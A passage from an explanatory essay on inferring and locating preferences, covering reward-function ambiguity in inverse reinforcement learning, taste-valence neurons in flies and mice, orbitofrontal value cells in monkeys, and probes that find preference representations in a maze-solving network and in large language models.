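| Eat chocolate | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Walk right to the vanilla stall | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 | −9 |
| Eat vanilla | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = 10 | 15 |

An agent with reward function R likes both flavours, likes chocolate more, and doesn't care about the walk. An agent with R' gets no reward from chocolate, loves vanilla, enjoys walking left and hates walking right. Under R, going left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Under R', going left is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 and going right is worth −9 + 0.9 × 15 = 4.5. Both agents go left, and both would give up the same amount to do so.

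The totals match because the potential added on arriving at a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every route. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, apart from rescaling the rewards, potential shaping is the only change of this sort that is safe without further knowledge of the environment. Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that even unlimited data leave the potential undetermined, including when the agent's choices are noisy.

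### When the ambiguity matters

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) propose testing whether all the reward functions that fit the data give the same answer for the purpose at hand. R and R' are equally good for programming a robot to walk from this corner to the right stall, but if the purpose is to decide which flavour to put in the agent's freezer, the answer is chocolate under R and vanilla under R'.

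The two can also lead to different choices once the world changes. Suppose the stalls swap places, so that the left path now leads to vanilla. An agent with R goes right, where the chocolate now is. An agent with R' also goes right if what it liked was reaching the chocolate stall. If it liked the left-hand path itself, going left is now worth 9 + 0.9 × 15 = 22.5 and going right is worth −9, so it goes left and eats vanilla. Rawat and Rust (2026) make the general point in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that reward functions that score actions and fit equally well in one environment can imply different behaviour in another.

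Skalse and colleagues proved a stronger result for rewards that depend on where an action leads. While the chocolate stall is on the left, the agent can never walk left and arrive at vanilla, so we can't learn from its behaviour how much it would like that. After the swap, walking left to vanilla is one of its two options. A reward function learned before the swap could assign any value to that option, so it could predict either choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what remains predictable in such cases.

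They also found that a perfectly rational agent's choices reveal less about its preferences than those of an agent that makes random mistakes. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate shows how strongly the agent prefers one option to another, but only if its mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly. Even then, the noisy agent's policy doesn't reveal the potential, so R and R' remain indistinguishable at the corner.

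Economists often deal with this by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state, for example that walking away is worth zero. According to Rawat and Rust, this is enough to calculate all the other rewards from a noisy agent's policy, provided the researcher also knows how the agent discounts the future and what it expects each action to lead to. At the street corner, assuming that both walks are worth zero would rule out R'. But if the right-hand path is steep and the agent hates climbing, the assumption is false, and the model will get the rewards wrong even though it fits every observed choice perfectly.

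### A hand of poker

The agent at the corner knew what was at each stall. When beliefs are uncertain too, even fairly ordinary behaviour can be impossible to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand against Bob, a full house of kings over tens. Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, and the better hand wins the money, or she can fold and let Bob win it.

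Alice may want the money. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win.

| | Alice thinks she has the better hand | Alice thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | call | fold |
| She wants Bob to win | fold | call |

Alice calls either because she worked out the odds and wants the money, or because she trusted Bob's confidence and wants to lose. In both cases she is perfectly rational given her beliefs, and neither motive is far-fetched.

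In some games, a researcher can safely assume what the players want. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about their chances when serving from where they aimed their serves. This worked because it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game.

Alice's other behaviour might help, but it is also ambiguous. She might have played to win all evening so that Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent at the end. We could ask her, but she has reasons to hide both her feelings and how she reads her opponents. The best experiment is probably to let her secretly see Bob's cards. If she then calls with the winning hand, she presumably wants the money. Like showing the ice-cream agent a full tub of vanilla, this test works by fixing what the agent believes. It still assumes that Alice acts sensibly on what she wants, and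 Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we make many such assumptions whenever we interpret another person's behaviour.

### Assuming that the agent is nearly rational

The most common way to resolve the ambiguity is to assume that the agent usually picks the better option and that its mistakes are random. This excludes the minimiser, and it can work well. Rawat and Rust describe a model that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, including how they trade off distance against traffic, hills and scenery. Its recommendations improved the researchers' measure of route quality by 16–24%. People know a lot about their regular journeys, and a recommendation can be useful even if the reward function behind it isn't exactly right.

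The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. For example, someone might prefer to eat fruit and regret every bowl of ice cream, yet choose chocolate ice cream over fruit 90% of the time when the tub is in sight. From these choices, the Bradley-Terry model would assign chocolate a utility about 2.2 higher than fruit. Ten thousand more observations would make that estimate more precise but no more accurate, because the model cannot represent temptation.

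Researchers can try to model the mistakes better. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes adding known biases by hand from learning the planner from data. Learning the planner from choices runs into the original problem unless the researcher adds something else, such as the assumption that the planner is close to rational or examples in which the reward is known. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Skalse therefore thinks a lot depends on whether a slightly wrong model of the planner leads to a slightly wrong reward function or a badly wrong one.

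### Watching the agent in several environments

If too many reward functions fit an agent's behavior in one environment, a researcher can observe the agent in others. For example, watching what it does after the stalls swap places would rule out the version of R' in which it loves the left-hand path. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that a researcher who can design the environments freely needs surprisingly few of them.

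Their method first finds the agent's favourite and least favourite options, then scores the others against them. With ten flavours, for example, the researcher pairs them up, lets the agent keep one or switch to the other, and repeats this with the winners. Four rounds are enough to find the favourite, and another four to find the least favourite. If these are chocolate and vanilla, they score 1 and 0. The researcher then offers each remaining flavour against a gamble between chocolate and vanilla, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If that happens for strawberry at a 60% chance of chocolate and a 40% chance of vanilla, strawberry scores 0.6. Each round of gambles halves the range of possible scores, and one environment can test all the flavours at once, so seven rounds are enough to find every score to within a hundredth.

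That makes 15 environments. In general, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. The method recovers the whole reward function except for its zero point and its unit, which don't affect behaviour. Amin and Singh have to assume that the agent is not indifferent to everything, because an indifferent agent could have given the same answers by chance.

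Real experimenters can't redesign the world at will, so Amin and Singh also studied mazes in which the researcher can only move walls. In one example, an agent always heads for a particular square. By moving the walls, the researcher discovers that the agent also values a second square, and prefers it when the first is at least 11 steps away and the second is no more than four.

All of this assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. The minimiser behaves the same as the maximiser in every choice, gamble and maze, because its two minus signs always cancel. Someone who can't resist chocolate may also be tempted in all 15 environments. Observing the agent in more environments therefore rules out the reward functions that a rational agent's behaviour in a single environment leaves open, but it doesn't show that the agent is rational.

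### Adding assumptions about psychology

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about an agent's rewards or its planner that nobody could derive from observing the agent alone. People seem to make them all the time. We see only each other's behaviour, yet we often agree about what somebody wants and when they are making a mistake. Since the ambiguity applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share some assumptions beyond simplicity.

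One such assumption might be that people smile when they get something they like. If the ice-cream agent smiles after every scoop of chocolate, this assumption favours the maximiser over the minimiser. Without the assumption, the smile is just another output, and we can write a planner that smiles at things it dislikes. The same applies if the agent says "I love chocolate", because what an agent says is also part of its policy.

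Other plausible assumptions are that people regret choices that went against their wishes, that they speak more honestly in private than in front of their boss, and that their preferences change more slowly than their beliefs. The assumption about regret would help distinguish the reluctant chocolate eater from a chocolate lover who makes the same choices. But any of these assumptions can be wrong. For example, an agent that wants to please the observer might smile whenever it eats chocolate and never mention that it prefers vanilla.

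Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that we could use evolution to avoid such assumptions in practice. The approach would treat many of our biases as sensible solutions to problems our ancestors faced, and work out the planner from those problems. They also object that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they think is plainly false.

Several independent assumptions that support the same conclusion are more convincing than one. If a person chooses chocolate, smiles while eating it, never regrets it and recommends it to friends in private, it would be unreasonable to insist that they might hate it. But this agreement is evidence of their taste only if we already accept that smiles, regrets or private remarks usually reflect what people want.

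## How has a taste preference been located in a brain?

Biologists who study taste assume that an animal finds a taste good if it approaches the taste, swallows more of it and learns to follow whatever leads to it. They can then look for the cells that produce this behaviour, and change those cells to see whether the behaviour changes.

### One pair of neurons in a fly

Christie, Dadyala and colleagues (2025), in *From perception to valence*, searched the fruit fly's brain for the neurons that make sweetness attractive. They distinguish the identity of a taste, such as "sweet", from its valence, which is how good or bad the taste is for the animal. Valence can change while identity stays the same, since flies learn to avoid a sugar that was paired with something unpleasant.

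The search used 241 lines of genetically engineered flies. In each line, a different small set of neurons produced a light-sensitive protein. Christie and colleagues put up to eight flies at a time in a dark chamber and lit half of it with red light, which switched on those neurons in any fly that walked in. If the flies gathered on the lit side, they presumably found the activity of those neurons rewarding.

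One of the lines that preferred the light had the protein in a cluster of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, and in a single pair of neurons in the part of the brain that handles taste and feeding. The flies still preferred the light when the researchers kept the protein out of the dopamine neurons, which had seemed the more likely cause, so the pair was responsible. Other scientists had already mapped these two neurons and named them "fox", but nobody knew what they did. In Armstrong's terms, biologists had white-box knowledge of this part of the fly but lacked the label.

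Christie and colleagues set four criteria for neurons that assign a valence to a taste and tested the fox neurons against each, usually with about 24 flies per group. A preference for the light was not enough to locate a taste preference in the brain.

| Criterion | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: activity in the neurons makes a taste attractive | Activate fox whenever the fly drinks from one of two probes of agar, a tasteless jelly | Flies drank more from that probe |
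| Able to override a taste's own valence | Do the same with agar that contains quinine, which is bitter | Flies drank more from that probe |
| Necessary: without the neurons, sweet signals lose their appeal | Activate the fly's sweet-sensing neurons while fox is silenced | Flies no longer ate more, and learned less |
| Identity left intact | Silence fox and offer a choice of sucrose (table sugar) or agar | Flies preferred sucrose as much as before |

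The evidence that fox is sufficient is strong. With fox active, well-fed flies ate more and thirsty flies drank more water. Flies also learned to seek out an odour they had smelled while fox was active. However, the plain agar test doesn't distinguish fox from the sweet-sensing neurons or the Fdg neurons, which trigger feeding movements, because flies also drank more when the researchers activated either of those. The quinine test is more specific, since at a concentration of 0.5 millimolar, only activating fox clearly increased drinking from the paired probe. In the odour test, activating Fdg left no memory of the odour.

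Activating fox no longer increased drinking when the quinine concentration was 1 millimolar, twice that in the main test. Christie and colleagues take this as a sign that fox changes how good a taste is. If fox simply forced the fly to drink, the bitterness should have mattered less.

The evidence that fox is necessary is more mixed. Flies avoided light that silenced fox, and silencing it abolished the extra eating that the sweet-sensing neurons normally cause. But silencing fox, whether briefly or permanently, did not reduce how much flies normally ate. Flies did not avoid an agar probe that silenced fox when they drank from it, and they did not learn to avoid an odour paired with silencing. When one of two agar probes activated the sweet-sensing neurons, silencing fox reduced sips from that probe but left the flies' relative preference for it about the same.

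The sucrose test is the hardest to interpret. Christie and colleagues conclude from it that flies with fox silenced still recognise sweetness, which is probably right. But these flies also still preferred sucrose to agar, and a fly that recognised sugar but found nothing good about it would have no reason to choose it. Either another pathway also makes sugar attractive, or the silencing was incomplete. When the alternative was quinine, silencing fox weakened the preference for sucrose, according to the paper's text, though the figure caption lists only a "not significant" threshold for that comparison. The flies still favoured sucrose over quinine. Fox can create a preference for a taste, but a fly's ordinary preference for sugar doesn't seem to depend on fox alone.

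Christie and colleagues also traced where the signal goes next. In a simulation based on a wiring diagram of the whole fly brain, they stimulated the sweet-sensing neurons and counted how many dopamine neurons in the fly's learning centre responded. Silencing fox in the simulation almost eliminated the response. In real brains, activating fox activated many of the same dopamine neurons. When the researchers blocked those neurons in living flies, activating fox still made the flies eat more but no longer taught them to seek out an odour. The signal apparently splits after fox, with one branch affecting what the fly eats now and another what it looks for later.

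### Sweet and bitter in mice

In mammals, signals from the tongue pass through the brainstem and the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, to the taste cortex. *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* (Lee and Owyang, 2017) describes experiments on two areas of the mouse taste cortex, one associated with sweet tastes and the other with bitter. Researchers made neurons in one of these areas sensitive to light, then let the mouse move between two chambers, where the light came on in only one. Mice with light-sensitive neurons in the sweet area preferred that chamber, and mice with them in the bitter area avoided it. In a second test, stimulating the sweet area made mice lick more from a water bottle, while stimulating the bitter area made even thirsty mice lick much less.

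The amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, helps to link stimuli with their value. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* (Fu, Minokoshi and Nakajima, 2021) reports that the sweet area sends signals to the basolateral amygdala and the bitter area to the central amygdala. Activating only the neurons that run to the basolateral amygdala made mice lick more water, and activating only those that run to the central amygdala made them lick less.

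The separation isn't complete. Fu and colleagues also describe mice that had to learn to lick after a cue for sucrose and hold back after a cue for quinine. When researchers blocked signals from the taste cortex to one part of the central amygdala, the mice failed to learn to hold back and also became worse at licking for sucrose, so that route matters for learning about both good and bad tastes.

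It is also unclear whether light on the sweet area made the water taste sweet or made it attractive without changing its taste. A mouse would lick more in either case, so we can't tell which happened from its licking. A better test is to train the mouse to report what it tastes, whether or not it likes it. Fu and colleagues describe mice that learned to go to one port after tasting something sour and to another after tasting water or something bitter. When researchers activated certain neurons in the brainstem while the mice licked plain water, the mice went to the port for sour.

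A recording experiment suggests that activity in the taste cortex depends more on how much a mouse likes a taste than on which taste it is. Raymond, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Neural coding in gustatory cortex reflects consumption decisions*, attached miniature microscopes to the heads of 15 mice and tracked 2,098 neurons over several days. Eight of the mice drank lithium chloride, which tastes much like table salt to a mouse but makes it ill, and afterwards they avoided salt. About as many neurons responded to salt as before, and about as strongly, but the overall pattern of activity had become less like the pattern for tastes the mice drank readily and more like the pattern for bitter quinine.

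Four of the mice then had repeated chances to drink salt without getting ill. As they became willing to drink it again, the pattern moved back. The salt was chemically the same throughout, so its identity can't explain the change. Raymond and colleagues conclude that the taste cortex mainly represents palatability, which they define as the animal's willingness to consume something. They recorded activity without altering it, so the experiment doesn't show that the pattern makes a mouse drink or refuse.

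None of these circuits explains a preference for chocolate over vanilla, since both kinds of ice cream are sweet. To explain such a preference, researchers need to compare two things the animal likes and measure how much more it likes one of them.

### How many drops of one juice is another worth?

Most of this evidence comes from monkeys. Ballesta and colleagues showed a monkey two offers of juice, one after the other. Each offer appeared on a screen as a set of coloured squares. The colour indicated the type of juice, and the number of squares indicated the amount. The monkey then chose by looking at one of two targets. The amounts varied over a session of about 400 trials.

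Call the preferred juice A and the other B. Leaving aside the order of the offers, the probability that the monkey chooses B is

P(B) = Φ(a0 + a1 ln(qB / qA)),

where qA and qB are the amounts on offer and Φ is the bell-curve function from the Thurstone model. A computer finds the a0 and a1 that best fit the session's choices. The monkey is indifferent when P(B) is 50%, which happens when the expression inside the brackets is zero. Solving for the ratio of the amounts gives the relative value of the two juices:

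ρ = qB / qA = exp(−a0 / a1).

If a0 is −2.2 and a1 is 2, then ρ = exp(1.1), or about 3, so one drop of A is worth about three drops of B. A monkey with a0 = −1.1 and a1 = 1 would value the drops in the same ratio but choose less consistently.

| Offer | Chooses B if a0 = −2.2, a1 = 2 | Chooses B if a0 = −1.1, a1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 1 of B | 1% | 14% |
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | 21% | 34% |
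| 1 drop of A or 3 of B | 50% | 50% |
| 1 drop of A or 4 of B | 72% | 61% |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | 92% | 76% |

On a graph, each column forms an S-shaped curve. The curve's position shows the relative value of the juices, and its steepness, a1, shows how consistently the monkey chooses. An experiment that changes the brain can shift the curve, flatten it, or do both.

*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) stresses that any such measure requires a choice, because value is subjective.

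### Three groups of cells

Researchers can use the relative value from the choice curve to calculate what each offer is worth to the monkey, then look for neurons whose firing rates vary with that value. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, just above the eyes, contains many of them. Recordings published in 2006, which Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review, revealed three groups of neurons there. *Offer value* cells track the value of one particular juice on offer. *Chosen value* cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey takes. *Chosen juice* cells indicate only which juice it takes.

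Suppose one drop of A is worth three drops of B. In units of one drop of B, the cells would track these quantities on three trials:

| Offer and choice | Offer value of A | Offer value of B | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 2 B, takes A | 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 2 A or 2 B, takes A | 6 | 2 | 6 | A |
| 1 A or 6 B, takes B | 3 | 6 | 6 | B |

A cell that tracks the offer value of A and a cell that tracks chosen value behave the same way on the first two trials but differ on the third, when the monkey turns A down. Researchers need many different offers to tell the groups apart. They also tested other quantities, such as the total value of both offers and the difference between them, but these explained the firing less well.

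The firing didn't depend on which side a juice was on or which way the monkey had to look to get it, so the cells weren't simply tracking a preference for one side, like that of the agent that always takes the left-hand tub. A cell that encoded the value of apple juice also fired the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. Choices based on fixed values like these can't form a cycle.

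Other experiments also varied the delay before the juice arrived or the effort needed to get it, and cells in the region combined these with the amount of juice. In one experiment, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the cells' firing reflected the combined value of the juice and the picture. Fu and colleagues describe monkey orbitofrontal neurons that responded to a sucrose solution when the animal was hungry but not when it was full.

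These signals may also reflect calories rather than flavour. In hungry mice, stimulating orbitofrontal cells that respond to feeding increased licking for a drink with calories, but not for the calorie-free sweetener saccharin. A value signal alone doesn't show whether an animal prefers chocolate milk to a diet drink for its taste or its calories.

### Changing a value with an electric current

The recordings provide only correlational evidence. To test whether the signals affect choices, Ballesta and colleagues passed electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys in experiments published in 2020. Cells for the two juices lie close together, so an electrode can't target only one group. A current raises the activity of both groups, and the effects would seem to cancel.

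The two effects don't always cancel, because the cells adapt to the range of values on offer. Suppose that in one session the offers of A range from 0 to 10 units of value and those of B from 0 to 5, and that each group of cells fires at 0 to 10 pulses per second across its range. One extra pulse per second then adds one unit to the value of A but only half a unit to the value of B. A current that adds one pulse per second to both groups should therefore make the monkey choose A more often.

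This predicts that the current should favour whichever juice has the wider range of values in that session. Across 96 sessions with a current of 50 microamps, the choice curve shifted in the predicted direction, though the relationship was moderate. In 33 cases, the researchers ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and the electrode in the same place, changing only the range of amounts. The bias usually changed with the range. The bias also appeared in sessions where the monkey chose both juices about equally often, so the monkey wasn't just falling back on its usual choice.

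A stronger current, of 125 microamps, instead made choices less consistent if it was on during the second offer, but not if it was on during the first. The monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen the second, so this result suggested that the current disrupted the comparison. But a current that strong can also affect nerve fibres that pass near the electrode, so the disruption might have occurred elsewhere in the brain.

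Ballesta and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with currents of only 5 to 15 microamps. They stimulated during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. The relative value of the juices stayed about the same either way. The curve became flatter only when the current was on during the second offer, as if the monkey's choices had shifted from the middle column of the choice table towards the right-hand one. The monkey didn't make more errors or respond more slowly, which makes distraction a less likely explanation. It also didn't rely more on habits, such as choosing the same side again.

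Together, the experiments show that activity in this region can change both how much a juice is worth to a monkey and how reliably the monkey picks the juice it values more. This is much stronger evidence of where a preference is located than a correlation would be, but it doesn't show that the monkey needs the region to have a preference.

### What happens without the region?

According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex keep their basic food preferences but lose some of the ability to update them. A healthy monkey that has eaten as much as it likes of one food tends to choose another, but monkeys with this damage switch much less. When choosing between combinations of foods, people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex were more likely than other people to make choices that formed a cycle.

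Damage to a brain region is permanent, and the rest of the brain may adapt to it. Researchers can avoid this problem by silencing the region for a few seconds at a time, but such experiments on rodents have produced conflicting results.

In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) trained six rats to choose between food pellets in flavours that included chocolate, banana, bacon and grape. Two touchscreens showed the offers as symbols. A symbol's shape stood for the flavour, and its number of segments stood for the number of pellets. On half the trials, the researchers used light to silence the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the part of that region nearest the middle of the brain. In control sessions, a blocked cable kept the light from reaching the brain.

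Silencing made almost no difference. On average, the rats treated one pellet of the preferred flavour as worth about 1.65 pellets of the other, with or without the light. The data were precise enough to detect a change of about a tenth. The choice curves didn't become flatter either.

The rats' preferences also remained consistent across three flavours. If one chocolate pellet is worth two grape pellets, and one grape pellet is worth 1.5 banana pellets, then one chocolate pellet should be worth three banana pellets. The rats' exchange rates roughly followed this rule whether or not the region was active.

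A null result like this could mean the light failed to silence the neurons, so Gardner and colleagues checked in two ways. In slices of brain tissue from three of the rats, light reduced the neurons' firing. Four rats also did a task in which each further pellet required more lever presses, and they gave up sooner when the region was silenced. The light was therefore strong enough to change behaviour, although it did not change the choice between flavours. In an experiment published in 2017, the same laboratory had silenced the lateral part of the region, further from the middle, and also found no effect on choices.

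Kuwabara and colleagues found the opposite in mice. Silencing the lateral orbital area flattened the choice curve in all seven animals and made the relative value of the two drinks vary much more between sessions. It also made most of the mice more influenced by their previous choice, which they tended to repeat or sometimes alternate from. The light used for silencing had no such effect in three mice without the light-sensitive protein, so the mice weren't just reacting to seeing it. Silencing also reduced licking slightly, but the sessions with the largest drop in licking weren't the ones with the worst choices.

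The researchers recorded 717 neurons in mice, and 301 responded to some aspect of the task. As in monkeys, many tracked the value of an offer or of the chosen drink, but the offer cells mostly tracked the value of the offer on one side, not the value of a particular juice.

There are several possible explanations for the disagreement:

- Several brain circuits may be able to support the same choice. Gardner and colleagues favour this view. If the orbitofrontal cortex goes offline, another circuit can take over, especially in a simple task.
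- The rats may have had too much practice. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the region matters most when a choice is new or the values are changing. Their rats had retrained for about five weeks after surgery and were tested over about eight more, so they may have relied on something like a stored rule for each pair of flavours.
- The tasks differed. The rats saw symbols on screens, while the mice smelled odours whose strength indicated the amount. Kuwabara and colleagues raise the possibility that small differences in design lead animals to decide in different ways.
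- The silencing may have been more complete in the mice. Kuwabara and colleagues activated inhibitory cells, which often shuts down a region more thoroughly than inhibiting its other neurons directly, as Gardner and colleagues did.

The lever experiment is some evidence against the last explanation, since the silencing did affect the rats. But partly silencing a region might impair performance on one task and not on another. Testing the same animals with both silencing methods, first on familiar flavours and then on new ones, would help to decide between these explanations.

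Research on monkeys has not established where the brain first computes the value of an offer. It could be in the orbitofrontal cortex or in an earlier area such as the taste cortex (Jezzini and Padoa-Schioppa, 2024, *Neuronal Activity in the Gustatory Cortex during Economic Choice*). *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes the division of labour between the orbitofrontal cortex and its neighbours as still under investigation.

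### What the searches required

Finding fox took genetics and a way of switching neurons on and off with light. The screen tested ten groups of six to eight flies from each of the 241 lines, or about 14,000 to 19,000 flies in total. Although the researchers had a full wiring diagram of the fly's brain, they found fox by watching where flies chose to stand.

The rodent experiments required brain surgery, engineered viruses to deliver the light-sensitive protein, and weeks of training. Kuwabara and colleagues collected 335 sessions from 19 mice, with 250 to 400 trials in a typical session. Raymond and colleagues implanted a lens in each mouse's brain and waited six to eight weeks for the animal to recover and the cells to become visible.

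In the juice experiments, researchers also had to measure the preference before they could find it in the brain. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes the usual procedure, in which researchers infer the values of goods from an animal's choices and then use those values to interpret its neural activity. Without the choice curve, they could not convert a firing rate of eight pulses per second into drops of juice. Because the cells adapt, the same rate can represent a different value in another session.

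In people, most of the evidence comes from brain scans, which measure changes in blood oxygen and can't distinguish individual neurons. Many scanning studies have found activity in the orbitofrontal cortex that tracks the value of food, money and other goods. Fu and colleagues report that other scans show less activity there as people become full and a taste becomes less pleasant. But the signals in people are often closer to the middle of the brain than the value cells in monkeys. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest several possible reasons: the regions may not correspond exactly between the two species, scans of the central orbitofrontal cortex are often distorted, and monkeys train for much longer before researchers record from them. Activity near the middle may also partly reflect bodily responses.

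Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that monkey and human brains look very similar for this kind of choice, and that people probably use the same circuit to choose from a restaurant menu. If so, a researcher could in principle find some cells in a person's orbitofrontal cortex that track offers of chocolate and others that track offers of vanilla. The method used in monkeys would require electrodes in the person's brain and a few hundred choices between different numbers of scoops. The researcher could tell from the choices alone which flavour the person prefers, and by how much.

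## How has a preference been located inside a neural network?

Researchers can read every activation in an artificial neural network and overwrite any of them. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this to a small network that other researchers had trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner instead.

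Some of this could be predicted without looking inside the network. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, predictions of whether the mouse would reach the cheese were right 82% of the time using only three distances. Always guessing that it would was right 71% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after Mini and colleagues allowed for the number of steps along the path, which would not be expected if the mouse cared only about how far it had to walk.

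Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, and in 11 of them the activations were high wherever the cheese was. They replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often made the mouse walk to the matching part of the maze instead of to the cheese. This edit failed for some targets, and even editing all 11 channels redirected the mouse less reliably than moving the cheese did, so the network probably tracks the cheese in other ways too.

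These edits probably did not change what the mouse wanted. A reader of the same team's earlier online write-up, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), asked why the channel should count as a motivation when it might simply encode where the cheese is. One reply was that any motivation will look like plain bookkeeping once it is broken down into simple operations. That may be true, but the reader is raising the problem of Armstrong's missing labels. Raising that activation resembles convincing the ice-cream agent that the chocolate is in the other tub, which changes the tub it goes to but not its tastes. The method also may not work on other agents. A follow-up project with several targets, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found that regions of strongly negative activation guided the choice of target and that the agent had not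 developed specialised channels.

### From choices to a preference vector

Gilg and colleagues looked for a value instead of a location. They used 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests. The model saw two tasks at a time, chose one and carried it out, so its choices had a consequence, unlike choices between the imaginary outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' questions. The researchers then used a Thurstone model to turn the choices into a utility for each task. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, used about 15 comparisons per task, and utilities from three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

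The next step was to show the model each task on its own, with no choice to make, and record the activations at the token that ends the user's message. In Gemma-3-27B, that gives a list of 5,376 numbers for each task. Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe to 4,000 tasks. With more weights than tasks, an ordinary fit could match every utility exactly and still be useless for a new task. They therefore used ridge regression, which picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

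Σ (u_i − w·x_i − b)² + α‖w‖².

The sum measures how far the predictions are from the utilities u_i. The last term adds up the squares of the weights, so a large α keeps the weights small. Gilg and colleagues used another 1,000 tasks to choose α and kept the last 1,000 for testing.

A probe could do well on new tasks just by recognising topics. If a model likes maths, an equation detector will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks into 14 topics, fitted the probe to 13 of them and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The correlation between predicted and measured utilities fell only from 0.87 to 0.83 in Gemma and from 0.94 to 0.87 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

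They also fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a text encoder, a program that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The encoder doesn't choose between the tasks, so its probe shows roughly how well a task's content alone can predict the utilities. The probes on Gemma and Qwen did better, and the gap was wider on topics left out of the fit. This rules out the simplest topic detectors, but the probes could still be detecting facts about a task rather than a preference, because a model's activations may contain facts that the encoder misses, such as how long the answer will be or how likely the model is to get it right.

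### Good or merely cold?

Gilg and colleagues call a representation evaluative if it depends on how favourable something is to the model in its current context, and descriptive if it does not. Representing an ice cream as "good" is evaluative, while representing it as "cold" is descriptive. In a person who always wants ice cream, the two occur together. If that person has a sore tooth, the ice cream is just as cold but less good. Researchers can therefore tell which kind of representation a probe has found by changing how much the agent wants something without changing the thing itself.

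With a language model, a sentence in the prompt is enough. Gilg and colleagues told the model "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", then measured how its choices and the probe's scores changed for tasks about cheese. They did the same for cats, gardening and other subjects. Three kinds of probe would respond differently:

| Prompt before a task about cheese | Probe that detects cheese | Probe that detects a match between prompt and task | Probe that detects value |
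|---|---|---|---|
| "You adore cheese" | no change | score rises | score rises |
| "You hate cheese" | no change | score rises | score falls |

The actual probe behaved like a probe that detects value. Across the tasks that the prompts targeted, changes in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with changes in how often the model chose the task.

A probe that only picked up on friendly or hostile words near the word "cheese" could also pass this test. Harder versions set two tastes against each other, for example by telling a model that it loves maths and finds cheese boring, then offering it a maths problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't determine how much the model should want that task, but the probe's scores followed the model's choices, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.88 in two designs. In another test, the prompt was a ten-sentence biography, and only one sentence changed, from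 a love of some subject to a dislike of it. Gilg and colleagues ranked 50 tasks by how much this change affected the probe's scores. The task on that subject ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

One test gave the model a new character. By default, a chatbot plays a helpful assistant, which Gilg and colleagues call the Assistant persona. Their "evil" persona is Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each, and added replies that carried out the requests. They then compared the probe's scores at the end of each reply. The table gives the probe's average score in Gemma for harmful tasks minus its average for harmless ones.

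| Persona | Preference vector | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |

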